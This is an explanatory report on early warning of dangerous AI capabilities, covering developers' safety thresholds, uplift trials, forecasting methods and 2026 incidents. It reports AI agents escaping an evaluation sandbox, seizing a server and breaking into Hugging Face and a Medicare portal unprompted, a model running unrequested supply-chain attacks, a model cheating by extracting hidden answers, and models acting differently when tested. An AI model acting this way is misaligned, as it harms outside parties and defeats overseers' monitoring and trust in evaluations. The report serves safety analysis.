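The method was a prototype, and Cremer and Whittlestone called for others to test it. Its warnings can be no better than the experts' map, and AI may reach a milestone by a shortcut, as Deep Blue did in chess. The two researchers also acknowledged that the method assumes some delay between milestones. If a canary ability leads to the others within weeks, it gives almost no advance warning.

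### Thresholds and the tests behind them

Developers now mostly look for specific dangerous abilities instead of signs of general intelligence. They use capability evaluations, which serve the same purpose as the sensors in an early-warning system. The cheapest evaluations are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Others give the model a practical task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. The most expensive are trials that compare how people perform with and without the model's help.

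A test result is of little use until someone decides what level of capability is dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the published policies of 12 developers. Most of these policies describe capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk unless the developer added strong new safeguards.

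Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds for dangerous capabilities critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Another level applies to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some areas, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

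Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment. The company may base them on test results, expert judgement and other information. When a model reaches a threshold, the company estimates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans focus on protecting the model from theft and adding safeguards against misuse.

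If Google DeepMind decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far off, its plan may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense if the test was easier than the real task. But the framework gives no numerical alert thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether a change was justified or just convenient.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found similar vagueness across the industry. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without tying them to a measurable condition. The scores rate written commitments,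 which may differ from what companies do, and some developers have since revised their frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues also criticised developers for judging risk relative to competitors. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company may consider a release less risky if another public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards. This is a fair estimate of the extra risk from one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

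### How early the alert has to sound

An alert threshold has to be low enough for the developer to finish its safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level of capability is a safety buffer, and its size depends on how fast AI improves, how often the developer tests and how long the safeguards take to finish.

Suppose ability doubles every four months, tests run every three months and safeguards take six months to build. In the worst case, ability passes the alert threshold just after a test. The developer discovers this three months later and needs another six months to prepare, nine months in all. Ability doubles 2.25 times in nine months, which multiplies it by about 4.8. The alert therefore has to sound at about a fifth of the dangerous level. In general, as a share of the dangerous level, the alert threshold is

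2^(−(test interval + time to build safeguards) ÷ doubling time)

| Ability doubles every | Tests run every | Safeguards take | Alert must sound at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 6 months | 21% of the dangerous level |
| 4 months | 1 month | 6 months | 30% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 35% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12.5% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12.5% |

Preparing safeguards in advance helps more in this example than monthly testing does. The buffer can also become too small if progress speeds up. If the developer sets the alert at 21 per cent and the doubling time then falls to three months, ability can reach the dangerous level after 6.75 months, more than two months before the safeguards are ready. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

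The intervals between tests may be irregular, however. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its early-warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Under its current framework, the company does full assessments around releases rather than on a fixed schedule. It conducts one before the first external release of a new frontier model, then decides whether later versions have changed enough to need another. It also runs lighter checks during development.

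The calculation assumes that capability grows smoothly, but it jumps when a new model arrives. If one model is at 20 per cent of the dangerous level, just under the alert threshold, and the next is six times as capable, the second is already past the dangerous level when the developer first tests it. The formula also needs a scale that can measure capability as a fraction of the dangerous level. The length of a computing task that a model can complete is such a scale, but there is no accepted scale for how much a model helps someone make a weapon.

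With a large buffer, some alerts will lead developers to adopt expensive safeguards years before they are needed. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that more than 100 AI specialists helped shape, calls for more precise measurement of AI risk, partly to reduce the need for large safety margins.

### Two trials in biology

Trials with people come closest to measuring the danger directly, because the danger depends on how much more a person can do with the model than without it. OpenAI published an early one, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, in January 2024. The company saw it as a possible tripwire, meaning that a clear result would call for caution and further testing.

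OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The version given to the biologists did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone wrote answers to tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat.

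Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for making multiple comparisons. But with about 25 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

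Someone with a good written plan may still fail at the laboratory bench. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic code.

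Only 5.2 per cent of the novices with AI completed the full workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it (about four people and five people, respectively). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

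Most novices failed whether or not they had AI, which suggests that written tests can overstate the practical danger from beginners. But so few succeeded that the main result is imprecise. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group, so AI could still have nearly doubled the chance of completing the workflow. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who may benefit more because they already have the manual skills.

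Neither study can show what newer models would do. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by October 2026. At the doubling rate in the example above, ability would have grown about tenfold since the trial ended, though nobody knows whether usefulness in a laboratory grows that fast. A trial of this kind is accurate, but if recruitment, laboratory work and analysis take six months, the buffer shrinks by another one and a half doublings before the results are ready.

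### From High to Critical in seven months

Developers can test cyberattack skills faster, because a model can attempt an attack on simulated computers without a human helper. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for these skills, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck that limits attackers today, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

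On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* described this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the next level, Critical, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

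The February classification gave just under seven months' warning that Critical models were coming. That would have been barely enough in the example above, where safeguards take six months. The specific warning about Astra came only 25 days before the Critical classification, so safeguards had to be largely ready by the time of that warning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations, with its cyber filters switched off. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that the real targets install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

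These percentages depend on both a model's ability to carry out the attack and its tendency to attempt it. A model that was capable of the attack but stuck to its assignment would score zero, so 29.2 per cent is a minimum for Astra's ability under those conditions. The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol could reflect greater skill, less restraint or both. The institute published its results on 28 September, after Astra's release had begun, so they could only confirm the danger to the public.

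### Is a precautionary classification a low alarm threshold?

A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out the danger accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers. Under the cost-loss rule, this makes sense when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they would prevent. If "ruling out" means getting the probability below 5 per cent, the policy suits a developer whose safeguards cost about a twentieth of the loss they would prevent if the danger is real.

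However, whether a model reaches this threshold depends on the quality of the test as well as on the model. Suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a test then does not detect it. If the test detects the ability in 90 per cent of models that have it, and never reports it in models that lack it, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent and the developer can rule the ability out. If the test detects the ability in only half of the models that have it, the chance is still 11 per cent, and the same model with the same result would need a precautionary classification. Better tests can therefore reduce false alarms, and a developer with poor tests should be more cautious.

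Precautionary classifications are also hard to check. Once a developer adds safeguards, the absence of an attack doesn't show whether the classification was correct or a false alarm, just as a famine warning can look false when early aid prevents the famine. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted stronger biological safeguards for new models without having established that the models needed them. Hong and colleagues' result is at most weak evidence that these were false alarms, because their trial covered only novices and could not exclude a substantial benefit.

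If a developer classifies every new model as High, the label no longer shows which models are more dangerous than others. OpenAI's second level, Critical, restores some of that information, as graded alerts do for storms and avalanches. That level is useful only if OpenAI's tests can still show when a model has moved from High to Critical.

### Why a low score may be wrong

Passing a test shows that a model can do something, but a model may fail at something it can do because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little computing time or the wrong tools. AI researchers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". Google DeepMind tries to test its models with the extra software and computing power that users are likely to add. In its framework, the company also acknowledges that, for misuse, outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing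 the risk. It doesn't expect this problem when it assesses models' ability to do AI research, because it uses its own models for that work as intensively as anyone and can also check whether its own progress has sped up.

Weak elicitation reduces the safety buffer. If a test brings out only half of a model's true ability, the model is one doubling ahead of its test result. In the example, the alert would come four months late, and the safeguards would be ready four months after the model reached the dangerous level. To compensate, the developer would have to set the alert at about 10 per cent of the dangerous level instead of 21 per cent.

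Testing with too few attempts can have the same effect. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in one try out of 100. A test with 20 runs would produce no successes 82 per cent of the time. An attacker who could try 300 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and failures have no consequences for the attacker. For such attacks, a developer needs to estimate how many times an attacker could try as well as how often the model succeeds.

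Some models can also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, so their results may not show what they would do in real use.

The opposite problem arises when a test becomes too easy. Once every new model scores close to 100 per cent, the test can't show how much they differ or how fast they are improving. Japan's early magnitude estimate for the 2011 earthquake levelled off for a similar reason. In May 2026 METR warned that its tests could not reliably measure models able to complete tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours. A test that has reached its limit can still justify a precaution, because it can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. But developers then need harder tests to tell High from Critical, and models keep improving while specialists build those tests.

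## Can AI capabilities and harms be forecast before they appear?

A capability evaluation tests a model that already exists, so the developer learns of a dangerous ability only after building the model. A forecast could give earlier warning. Researchers have tried extending past trends, using small models to predict how large ones will perform, using small tests to estimate how often rare behaviour will occur, and asking panels of forecasters.

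### Extending a trend

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the best-known trend, METR's time horizon. It rates a model by the length of task it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR pays specialists, mostly in software, to attempt the tasks and averages their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

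chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted number h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. If b is 0.86, a model with a horizon of two hours succeeds on 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks and 20 per cent of ten-hour tasks.

The horizon is an average over tasks that vary greatly in difficulty for AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original test. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

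To make a forecast, an analyst assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at a fixed interval:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(days ahead ÷ doubling time)

The result depends heavily on which past models the analyst uses to estimate the doubling time. METR (2026) published three estimates in January. The table applies each of them to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes:

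| Models used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for September 2026 | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 14 hours | July 2028 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 24 hours | September 2027 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 49 hours | February 2027 |

Fitting a trend to a long period includes more AI models, but it gives weight to years when progress was slower. A trend fitted only to a recent period follows the current pace, but it rests on few models and the pace may not last. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the first half of an S-shaped curve also looks like steady doubling, so the data can't show when growth will slow, just as early measurements of a moving slope can't show whether it will collapse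 or settle.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in these estimates changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in them could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 131 days, that would move a forecast date by about five months.

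### Why METR's scale failed above 16 hours

To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. With b still at 0.86, the formula gives a horizon of 60 hours for a model that succeeds on 80 per cent of 12-hour tasks and 90 hours for one that succeeds on 85 per cent. One or two extra successes on the 31 long tasks can make that difference. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

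Cheating by models made the measurement even harder. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs with cheating.

In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. OpenAI released Astra in September. The two faster trends forecast horizons of 24 and 49 hours for that month, and a 40-hour working week falls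 between them.

This only weakly supports the faster trends, because the new test contains different tasks and METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, the starting point, ranged from about 3 to 12 hours. Starting from 12 hours, even the slowest trend would have reached 33 hours by September.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, but much real work cannot be checked this way. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

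Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies. He calculates that AI succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap is expected, because METR's times come from people new to the task, and an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster.

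OpenAI's agents have also improved rapidly on longer tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October 2026, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. But the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

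That calculation is rough, especially for the 80 per cent horizon, which is far below the task lengths in the data. Still, it suggests that the choice of success rate can change a forecast as much as the choice of years. METR found similar trends at both rates on its own tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 per cent is a low bar and does not show whether a system is reliable. Reliability matters to a company that wants to replace an employee, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

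### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers can also train a series of small models and extrapolate to a large one. The most predictable quantity is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in text it has not seen. Over a wide range, loss follows a scaling law:

loss = a × C^(−k) + c

C is the amount of computing used in training, c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and a and k are fitted numbers. If the removable part is 1.00 for a small model and 0.80 for one trained with ten times as much computing, the law predicts 0.64 with 100 times the small model's computing and 0.51 with 1,000 times. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing.

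A lower loss does not show what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, so extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted them. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at three-digit addition and subtraction, but performance jumped at 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

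Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the score is p^10:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
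|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's chance of getting each part of an answer right may rise steadily while its test score stays near zero and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

Their explanation makes some abrupt abilities more predictable, but these abilities still appear suddenly to the people they affect. An attacker who needs all ten steps to work gains little from a model that usually gets nine right. If evaluators know what the steps are, they can get earlier warning by scoring each one separately.

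Test scores can change quickly from one AI model to another. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Engadget, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Partial scores might have given some warning, but the institute had not planted a particular route into the network, so it had no fixed list of steps to score.

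In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed another way to predict an ability before it appears. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A small model that does no better than chance may start to improve after fine-tuning, and with more examples, the ability appears in smaller models. The researchers measured how the model size at which the ability appears changed with the number of examples, then extrapolated to estimate that size without fine-tuning. In some cases, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing as those they had tested.

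That warning is useful if the next model is about four times as large, but less useful if a developer makes a bigger jump or improves the model by other means. Later tests of scaling predictions have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published data and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the pattern.

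Forecasts for the whole industry can still come close. In February 2025 Govind Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best AI systems would solve 87 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the beginning of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81 per cent by then. This is only one benchmark, and companies were competing on it.

### Projecting rare behaviour

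A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests before releasing it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate what such a test would miss. The method starts with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. This probability may be too small to measure by repeating the request, but for a specific harmful text, researchers can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

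The more requests users send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, describe how the largest value grows with the number of cases. For the most dangerous requests, the share with an elicitation probability of at least p roughly follows

share = c × (−log p)^a

The researchers fit c and a to the highest probabilities in the test. They then set the share to 1/n to calculate the highest probability they expect among n requests.

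Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10^(−8), or one in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−6), or one in a million. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in requests, so the worst of a million requests would have an elicitation probability of about one in 340.

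Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of behaviours that included helping to make dangerous chemicals and seeking power, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had used for the fit. The method could predict when these behaviours would appear, but small errors grow as the forecast extends to more requests. If the worst of the 1,000 requests in the example had a probability of one in 2.5 million instead of one in a million, the forecast for a million requests would be about one in 1,900 instead of one in 340.

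*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a related calculation. If a share s of requests exceeds some limit of risk, the chance that at least one of n requests does so is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If one request in 2,000 exceeds the limit, the chance that at least one of 10,000 requests does is 99.3 per cent. The researchers checked their approach by using 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 requests to predict the risk in the other 70 per cent, which was little more than twice as many requests as they had measured. The set was also less varied than its size suggests, because it had only 309 original requests, each in 25 paraphrases.

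Both methods assume that users' requests resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of requests, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may use it in new settings. In either case, the curve would have been fitted to requests unlike those the model receives. A weather model trained only on weaker cyclones failed on the strongest ones for a similar reason.

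Evaluators can instead search for the requests that produce the worst behaviour. They may find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, or miss dangerous behaviour because they searched in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real requests after release. The data would then match actual use better, but the warning would come only after people had started using the model.

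### Panels of forecasters

When data are scarce, researchers ask people for forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). The superforecasters put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts put it at 8.6 per cent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced in July 2025 that their AI systems had reached that standard.

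FRI's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) found that experts had also underestimated AI progress in an area with more direct consequences for safety. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts did not expect this before 2030, but tests for the study indicated that a model released in April 2025 had already done it. By their own estimates, the risk was therefore about five times as high as they had thought. However, the later laboratory trial with novices suggests that written tests can overstate how much practical help AI gives.

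AI specialists have also underestimated the pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a November 2026 investigation in which METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15 to 30 per cent during the year. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so the top of Greenblatt's forecast falls at the bottom of it.

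Forecasters can underestimate AI's test scores and still overestimate the practical effect of those scores. AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, described a rapid take-off in AI programming. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100, although it had warned that benchmark times might differ greatly from real ones.

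### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

Quantitative risk models try to estimate that practical effect. Steve Barrett and colleagues built nine for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. In simplified form,

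yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each attack four times a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attacks per group to six and the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected harm almost triples to about $58 million, although none of those three factors doubles.

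Linking these factors to a test score is the difficult part. Barrett and colleagues asked experts, and language models playing the role of experts, how a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks would change each factor. They then ran many simulations with values drawn from the range of answers. If each of the four estimates is uncertain by a factor of two, and their errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. The error could be larger if the experts share a mistaken view of what the benchmarks measure.

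Such models are still useful for finding which assumption matters most, and parts of them can be tested because insurers and police can count attacks and losses. It is harder to establish how much AI contributed, because attackers rarely reveal their methods and defenders use AI too.

### Why nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks leading AI models to forecast catastrophes every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short justification (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). AIRO's headline figure is the median of four models' forecasts. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

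Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with those of its expert panel, which answered a similar question in May and June. The figures are the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10 per cent of the world's population:

| By | AIRO | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

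The four AI models' estimates differed widely. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5 per cent. Even if the estimates had agreed, that would not have been strong evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same text and can find the same published forecasts online.

AIRO also links risk to progress in AI. Each model forecasts the best score six months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and then estimates the risk if progress is faster or slower. For a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47 to about 0.67 per cent. These figures are the models' own estimates of how AI progress affects risk, and they may be wrong.

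FRI argues that these forecasts can be trusted because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, FRI's forecasting test. But a test can score forecasters within a reasonable time only if its questions are resolved soon, and skill at those questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. In the 2022 tournament, FRI found almost no relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

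Waiting until 2050 will not settle much either. The experts' forecast gives a 98 per cent chance of no catastrophe and AIRO's gives 94 per cent, so that outcome would favour the experts by a ratio of only 1.04 to one. A forecaster who had given a catastrophe a probability of zero would then get the best Brier score, even if the world had just been lucky. Reliably distinguishing a 2 per cent risk from a 6 per cent one would take about 140 independent cases, and we can observe only one, so we cannot check whether either forecast is well calibrated.

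AIRO also forecasts less extreme harms, such as AI-related incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Forecasts of smaller, more frequent harms will be easier to score. But their accuracy would support the forecasts of catastrophe only if similar causes produce both. A disaster that began with an AI system escaping human control might have little in common with a long series of frauds and cyberattacks.

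## What happens when a warning about AI is raised?

Forecasts of catastrophe may stay untested for decades, but two smaller incidents in 2026 let us measure how quickly people noticed that AI was doing something dangerous, told others and stopped it. Both involved agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating software. In June an OpenAI agent entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without being told to. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, also without being told to.

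### Two weeks' notice at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to have no open internet access. The agents got out while looking for material that would help them pass the test. Most of these dates come from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
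| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cyber evaluation but advise that they need not stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of a server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
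| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI had two weeks' warning from the monitoring tool. On 27 June staff learned that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they let the evaluation continue. In early July they fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests, but the agents then found a new way out. According to OpenAI, the managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were.

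OpenAI noticed nothing more until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, when it received an alert about agents attacking its own network. While investigating, staff found stolen login details for Hugging Face, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack on its own, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

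OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded that system in response to this incident, so the incident is not an independent test of it. Earlier detection also would not have solved the problem of 27 June, when staff received a warning and decided not to stop the run.

OpenAI's new response rule deals with that problem more directly. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A short pause disrupts little, so the cost-loss rule supports pausing even when the probability of a real threat is low. The June alert was genuine, so the new rule would have stopped that run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. It might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs.

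METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also reviewed the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the decision of 27 June or the six days between the end of the attack and OpenAI's next alert.

### Eighty-eight days to close a portal

The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents released to the Australian parliament, using Australian time:

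| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending breaks into the statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the public uses to report security problems |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
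| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to report it. Services Australia then needed less than six days to read the email, check the claim and close the portal. The agency rated the impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

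Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that OpenAI has learned it is better to give partial information early. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

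The May incidents had shown that agents would try to get round restrictions. The Medicare breach could also have served as a warning three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not yet found it.

### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

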